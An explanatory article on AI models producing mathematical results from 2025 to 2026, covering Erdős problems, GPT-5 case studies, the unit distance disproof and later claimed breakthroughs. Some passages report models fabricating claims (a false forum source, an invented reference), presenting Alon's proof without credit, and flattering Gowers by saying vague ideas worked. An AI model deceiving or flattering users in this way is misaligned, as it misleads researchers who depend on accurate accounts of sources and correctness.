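In another case in the November paper, GPT-5 did present an old proof without its source, and two experts, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, thought it was new. They had asked GPT-5 about clique-avoiding codes. A clique is a set of points with every pair joined. A parity check is a fixed graph G on n points, and another graph on the same points passes the check if it shares an even number of edges with G. Guruswami and Gopalan wanted to find the smallest number r of checks that can be chosen so that every clique on two or more points fails at least one.

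With n checks chosen at random, a given clique passes all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ cliques, so some choice of n checks catches every one. GPT-5 found this argument at once but then wrongly insisted that n was essentially the best possible. It gave a series of faulty proofs and claimed that one of the researchers had asked the question on an internet forum and received the answer n, both of which were false.

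When the researchers challenged it, GPT-5 produced a correct proof that r is at least n/2, rounded down. The proof represents a set of points by variables x₁, …, xₙ, each equal to 1 if the point is in the set and 0 if not. The number of edges that the set's clique shares with G is the sum of xₐx_b over the edges of G, a polynomial of degree 2. The Chevalley–Warning theorem implies that, modulo 2, polynomials in n variables have an even number of common zeros if their degrees add up to less than n. The proof applies this to the r polynomials from the checks together with x₁ + … + xₙ, which is zero for sets of even size. If 2r + 1 < n, the empty set cannot be the only common zero, so some non-empty set of even size has a clique that passes every check.

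Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a construction that matches this bound exactly. They later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton University had published the same result nearly three years earlier in *Graph-Codes*. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was identical to Alon's. The model appears to have reproduced his argument from training, although an independent derivation is hard to rule out. When the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro about the problem in a new session, it named Alon's paper.

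### Problems 333 and 728

It remained difficult to establish that a solution was new after OpenAI withdrew its claim. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's own checks left 212 candidate solutions. Human graders reached a verdict on 200 and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems turned out to have published solutions. The team had at one point counted nine new solutions, but literature checks reduced the number to five. They found searching the literature harder than verifying the proofs, and warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces work from its training without credit.

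On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained with GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself. The problem concerns a set A of whole numbers that make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers. The question is whether there is a set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every member of A is a sum of two numbers from B.

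Erdős and Donald Newman had effectively shown in 1977, before Erdős posed the question, that the answer is no. They proved that for almost every set A of n numbers up to N, B needs at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. If n is about N^0.6, A is sparse, but B still needs at least √N/2 members for large N. Repeating this over ever larger ranges gives an infinite counterexample. A member of the DeepMind team pointed out the 1977 paper within hours, because Aletheia had already found it. Barreto acknowledged the mistake, his second of this kind, and called it "gut-wrenching".

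Barreto and Price had more success with problem 728, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved by 4 January 2026. The problem is to determine how large k = a + b − n can be when a!b! divides n!k! and a and b are both at most θn for a fixed θ < 1. For any positive constants C₁ < C₂, the proof gives infinitely many examples with k between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

Sothanaphan explains the argument in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k turns the condition into the claim that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). One can check this separately for each prime p. By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of p in C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, adding it to itself takes two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. Primes above 2k cause no difficulty. For smaller primes,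 the proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that produce too few carries, or for which one of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. These bad values do not include every m in the interval, so a suitable m exists.

Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned the argument into a formal proof in Lean. Nobody found an earlier solution, and Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback, as The Decoder reported. But the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance, and Barreto stressed how closely it followed human arguments. Pomerance soon extended his methods and got similar results, so a specialist could probably have solved the problem if one had tried.

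### The unit distance conjecture

Many mathematicians had tried the next problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n. A finer grid can give more. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances and gives nearly 8n pairs.

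With the best choice of spacing, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. His unit distance conjecture said that the maximum over all arrangements is also n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) stands for a term that tends to zero.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the proof gives arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, for a fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. This value is small, but it does not shrink as n grows, so the advantage over Erdős's grid increases without limit.

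The points of a square grid correspond to Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with integers from larger number systems, called number fields, and let the degree of the field grow. Each field gives a lattice in a high-dimensional space, and the proof projects a bounded piece of it onto the plane. Each field's class number and discriminant work against the construction, but for suitable fields the number of available unit steps grows exponentially with the degree, fast enough to outweigh both. The number of points grows exponentially too, and faster, but the average number of unit distances per point is still at least a small fixed power of the number of points. Number theorists already knew how to build such fields using infinite class field towers.

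This time OpenAI consulted mathematicians before the announcement. Sellke and Sawhney, who by then had also joined the company, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof. OpenAI published it with an abridged version of the model's reasoning and a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, in which nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, simplified the proof and each gave an opinion of it. Timothy Gowers, for example, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". OpenAI said it had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but Epoch AI later complained that AI companies had disclosed little about the experiments behind such results.

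Bloom, who had objected to the October post, called the new result "both surprising and impressive". A month earlier he had listed the problem among his top ten Erdős problems, partly to rebut the idea that Erdős problems were all trivial and neglected. He had not expected AI to solve one of the ten so soon. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof, so Bloom wrote that the AI had unambiguously solved a $500 problem.

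Still, he would have been more impressed by a proof of the conjecture. The counterexample was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own grid. To find it, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know the relevant theory. Bloom thought few people met all these conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believed that a group with their combined expertise would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one.

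Bloom also asked whether the result had taught mathematicians anything about discrete geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes". In his view, it showed that number theory had more to offer the subject than people had suspected, though it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Quanta Magazine reported that he and three colleagues later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

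## November 2025 and after: the paper's four new results and later verdicts

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2025, included case studies of the step-size test and the Erdős literature search, along with four results that Bubeck and colleagues presented as new mathematics. Seven of the 14 authors had OpenAI affiliations, among them Kevin Weil, who had posted the withdrawn Erdős claim a month earlier. The paper made a smaller claim than Weil's post, describing the new results in its abstract as "modest in scope but profound in implication", given how fast AI was improving.

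The collection consists of cases in which GPT-5 helped, so it can't show how often GPT-5 helps. Bubeck and colleagues mention some failures and say that a few problems were the first of their kind they tried, but they give no overall success rate. They explain in some detail who did what.

### Erdős problem 848

The problem concerns sets A of whole numbers up to N such that, for every a and b in A (including a = b), the square of some prime divides ab + 1. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 (7, 32, 57 and so on) form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 5². So do the numbers that leave remainder 18. Each set contains about one in 25 of the numbers up to N, and Erdős asked whether any such set could be larger.

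Wouter van Doorn, who according to Quanta Magazine works for a customer-service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, had obtained an upper bound from the case a = b alone. In that case p² must divide a² + 1 for some prime p. Only primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, can do this, and each does it for 2 numbers in every p². The density of A is therefore at most

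1 − (1 − 2/5²)(1 − 2/13²)(1 − 2/17²)… ≈ 0.105

Mehtaab Sawhney asked GPT-5 Pro to improve on this. In his prompt, which built on a comment by Stijn Cambie on Bloom's site, he wrote that the existing bound overcounted and that a "stability-style analysis" might sharpen it. After 21 minutes the model suggested assuming that A contains a single exceptional number b, with a remainder other than 7 or 18, and using b to constrain the rest of A.

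If a number a in A has remainder 7 or 18, then 25 does not divide ab + 1, because b has the wrong remainder, so the square of some other prime must. That happens for only about 37% of such a, which cuts their contribution to the density from 0.08 to 0.029. The numbers with other remainders must still satisfy the condition on a² + 1 with a prime other than 5, and they contribute at most 0.025. The total is about 0.055.

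This bound was still above 0.04. GPT-5 Pro made numerous errors when it tried to go further, and Sawhney completed the proof. If b is even, then ab + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it either, and the bound falls to 0.038. A set as dense as Erdős's therefore contains no even exceptional number. Similar arguments give at most 0.036 if the exceptional numbers are all odd, and 0.029 if there are no exceptional numbers but A includes both remainders 7 and 18. So for all large enough N, no set is larger than Erdős's.

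Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". That seems fair, since the prompt had pointed to a type of argument but the model found the mechanism that made it work. They also noticed a general weakness in models, which propose plausible strategies without seeing the obvious examples that block them. They suspect this is because mathematicians rarely write down why an approach fails.

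### Convex body chasing

Christian Coester, a computer scientist at Oxford, used GPT-5 on a problem in which an algorithm sees a sequence of convex sets (shapes without dents or holes) one at a time and must move to a point in each before it sees the next. The algorithm's competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio of the distance it travels to the distance needed by someone who knew the whole sequence in advance. Earlier work had placed the best possible ratio in d dimensions between √d and d.

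One of Coester's questions was about the rule of always moving to the point of the current set nearest the start, when each set lies inside the one before. He asked whether this rule ever travels further than π/2 in a disc of radius 1 around the start, and he gave no hint. GPT-5 answered after 16 minutes that the distance has no upper bound.

In GPT-5's counterexample, the nearest point zigzags across a fixed line through the start, and each step is at right angles to the line from the start to the point. At distance r from the start, a step that turns through a small angle φ has length about rφ but multiplies r by only about 1 + φ²/2. If the angles shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum grows without limit but the sum of their squares stays bounded, so the point can travel arbitrarily far without leaving the disc. Someone who knew the last set in advance would have travelled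 a distance of at most 1. GPT-5's check that the sets could be arranged in this way was wrong, but Coester had an easy replacement. He wasn't sure he would have found the counterexample himself.

Coester also wanted a lower bound for every possible algorithm, and the main idea for this proof was his. The best earlier bound in the plane was 1.5358, higher than √2, and at first GPT-5 only proved that bound again. A preview of its reasoning mentioned π/2, about 1.5708, as a target without explanation. This was before Coester asked about the simple rule, and he thinks it may have helped inspire his plan. In that plan, an adversary presents a line through the start and slowly rotates it about a point at distance 1. The point of the line nearest the start traces a semicircle of length π/2, although a straight move of length 1 would have been enough. If the algorithm cuts inside the semicircle to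 save distance, the adversary rotates the line about a different point, chosen so that the shortcut becomes a detour.

An algorithm might provoke infinitely many switches at the same instant, and Coester was working on a cumbersome fix for this problem when GPT-5 suggested a simpler one. Its fix was to delay each switch until the algorithm is a small distance ε inside the curve, and then let ε shrink to zero.

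GPT-5 also found the extension to higher dimensions while Coester was stuck on the three-dimensional case. It split the space into k = ⌊d/2⌋ separate planes and used the planar argument in each. The algorithm travels at least kπ/2 in total, whereas the direct route is a diagonal of length √k, so the ratio is at least (π/2)√k. For large d this is about 1.11√d, which is 11% better than a bound from 1993, though the old bound is still better in three and five dimensions. The model made errors in carrying out the idea, but Coester found them easy to repair.

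### An inequality about trees

Bubeck, Sellke and Steven Yin obtained the other two results by running GPT-5 inside a scaffold designed for mathematical research. The scaffold had failed on a few Erdős problems, and the tree inequality was the first problem they tried outside that list.

A tree is a connected network without loops. Five connected points in a tree form either a path, a star with four arms, or a Y shape with one longer arm. Write P, S and Y for the number of each. In 2013 Bubeck and Nati Linial conjectured an infinite list of inequalities between these numbers. Bubeck and three other colleagues later proved the first, Y − 9S − P ≤ 6, and disproved all the rest except one. It remained open whether

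29Y − 42P − 144S

stays below some constant for every tree.

GPT-5, without web access, found a new and much shorter proof of the known inequality. With that proof in its prompt, it then proved that the open expression is at most 504. The proof writes the expression as a sum with one term for each point of the tree, and bounds each term by a quantity that depends only on the point's number of neighbours. For points with few neighbours, the argument relies on these counts being whole numbers. For instance, x(x − 1) is negative when x is ½ but never when x is a whole number.

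Apart from minor editing, the humans only wrote the prompts and checked the proofs, eliminating a few incorrect ones. Of the four results, this is the best evidence that GPT-5 could prove something new by itself. But few people had been trying to answer the question, and the paper that left it open had three citations in ten years.

### Recovering a network's history

At the 2012 Conference on Learning Theory, Jan Ramon and Constantin Comendant asked whether one can infer how a network grew from a single snapshot. In their model, a tree gains one point at a time. Each point has an attractiveness of 1 or w, with equal probability in the version GPT-5 tackled. A new point attaches to an existing one with probability proportional to the total attractiveness of that point's neighbours. The task is to work out w from a large tree without seeing the attractiveness of its points.

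GPT-5's answer was to count the leaves, the points with only one neighbour. In a tree of t points, the attachment weights add up to about (w + 1)t, and points of each kind have about half of the total. So about half of the new points attach to a point of attractiveness 1. A leaf of this kind has weight 1, and it stops being a leaf when something attaches to it. If such leaves make up a share x of the tree, then x settles where

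x = 1/2 − x/(w + 1), which gives x = (w + 1)/(2(w + 2))

The same reasoning gives (w + 1)/(2(2w + 1)) for leaves attached to points of attractiveness w. Together they make up a share

f(w) = 3(w + 1)²/(2(w + 2)(2w + 1))

For w = 2 the two shares are 0.375 and 0.3, so the leaves are 0.675 of the tree. The formula rises steadily from 2/3 at w = 1 towards 3/4, so the share of leaves determines w. (Values of w below 1 add nothing, because w and 1/w produce the same trees.)

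GPT-5 itself chose to look at leaves. The choice was not obvious, since in a similar model the share of leaves does not depend on the parameter. The scaffolded version of GPT-5 left out some routine details. When the researchers asked ordinary GPT-5 for them, it misapplied a theorem from 1971 and eventually gave a correct but needlessly complicated proof, which they replaced with a simpler one.

Ramon and Comendant had also asked for a guarantee that the tree size needed grows only polynomially with the accuracy required, and their question also allowed the two labels to have unequal chances. Bubeck and colleagues believe a more careful version of the argument would provide the polynomial guarantee, but they did not pursue it. The trees needed are likely to be large, since doubling w from 1 to 2 raises the share of leaves by less than one percentage point.

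### Gowers on working with GPT-5

Timothy Gowers, of the Collège de France and Cambridge, wrote a more reserved chapter for the same collection. He had not yet seen a language model make a decisive contribution to his research, but using one had saved him time. He once asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions was compact, which roughly means that every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. GPT-5 produced a proof in 22 seconds using a lemma he had never heard of, and he estimated that this saved him between one and three hours.

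One of Gowers's research students then pointed out that the condition Gowers had asked about was so strong that only multiples of a single function satisfied it. Gowers tried a weaker condition, and GPT-5 gave him a counterexample that fooled him for a while but was wrong. GPT-5 Pro gave the correct answer, but supported it first with an invented reference and then with a real paper attributed to the wrong authors.

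GPT-5 Pro was good at refuting precise ideas. Gowers was looking for graphs that seem random but contain no large cliques, and for two of his constructions the model almost immediately found a test that would distinguish them from random graphs. Its replies always began with praise for the idea. This flattery was more of a problem with vaguer ideas, because the replies stated that the ideas worked and filled in details that turned out to be wrong when checked.

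Gowers also has a rule that he should be a joint author with one of his PhD students only if he has struggled with the problem and come up with something that took more than standard expertise. A useful idea that occurs to him in discussion because he knows the field better is not enough. By this rule, GPT-5 had acted as a knowledgeable supervisor but had not earned authorship. Gowers was judging only his own conversations with it, and the tree inequality looks like a stronger case for authorship.

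Bubeck was more enthusiastic, saying the model had done a month of his work in an afternoon, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 generates the "most impressive LLM output" yet, says OpenAI researcher*. The same article reports that AI had saved Terence Tao several hours, which is closer to what Gowers described.

### First Proof and a change of mind

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten research-level problems as a test called First Proof. OpenAI judged that at least five of its internal model's ten answers were probably correct, and withdrew its earlier claim to have solved problem 2. Nature noted that the organisers never officially verified that round's answers and that nobody could rule out human help. OpenAI had admitted suggesting that the model retry promising strategies, which Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called a breach of the rules. For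 a later round the organisers ran the models themselves and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers. Scientific American concluded from that round that the models were useful but deeply flawed assistants.

Gowers wrote in November that a language model was not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. He revised that opinion in May, after an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. He said he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, and that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

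After a call with Bubeck, he mistakenly believed that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening considering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had instead found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea.

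Gowers tried to make the distinction precise by defining a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He thought the unit distance proof needed a fairly short set, telling the expert to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try number fields of increasing degree. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, on the number of distinct distances between points, would need many more. But he did not expect this difference to protect mathematicians for long. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

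Melanie Matchett Wood, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, raised a different concern, that the result did not show all the times AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. A Google DeepMind team did publish its agent's success rate that month. The agent had solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars each.

### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. One settled Erdős problem 183, which concerns networks in which every two points are joined by a coloured line. With two colours, six points are enough to force a triangle of a single colour. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential function of the number of colours. Other results answered a central open question in group theory by proving that non-sofic groups exist,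 and disproved a conjecture of Alain Connes about operator algebras.

The division of labour had changed since the previous November. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the system generated the mathematical arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI said that claiming human authorship for such proofs would be a misrepresentation.

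The formal proofs addressed whether the results were correct, but not how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten together. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read this as the cost of each, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems had used as much without being solved. He also wanted to see the prompts. Senén Barro, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, compared the figure to a lottery winner mentioning the price of the winning ticket but not the money spent on all the others. Barro accepted that this does not diminish the proofs. The unsuccessful attempts do matter to anyone who wants to know how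 likely the model is to solve the next problem, or what that would cost.

Barro also thought that inventing new concepts was "quite another matter" for a machine. That view became harder to defend in October, when OpenAI released 372 more results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she wrote that the AI had invented a completely new and bizarre code for its proof, but that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Aaronson added that humans had so far understood almost none of the 372 proofs.

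### Aaronson in November 2026

In September 2025 Aaronson was impressed that GPT-5 could suggest a single function for a lemma. On 8 November 2026 he wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that open problems were "dropping like flies". The latest was a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers cannot need superpolynomially fewer queries than classical ones on most inputs.

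On 19 November someone at a dinner asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of such things. The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge had obtained a proof of a generalised version with Anthropic's models. He reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

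Four days after that dinner, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The permanent of an n × n matrix has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant is easy to compute, but Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. One of OpenAI's August results had shown that formulas, a restricted kind of circuit, need size of order n⁴/log n. Anthropic's bound for general circuits, exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), grows faster than any power of n. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the accompanying Lean proofs certified correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

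He discussed another result in the same post, a deterministic linear-time algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on that problem. The three researchers credited OpenAI's 6.2 Astra with all the main ideas and described their own work as verifying the proof, then simplifying and clarifying it.

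The next evening OpenAI proved that no method can multiply two n × n matrices in fewer than about n^(9/4) steps, matching the exponent it had reached in October. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81. Aaronson, who titled his post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had doubted the common belief that the true exponent was 2, but he had never expected that proving it was larger would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.
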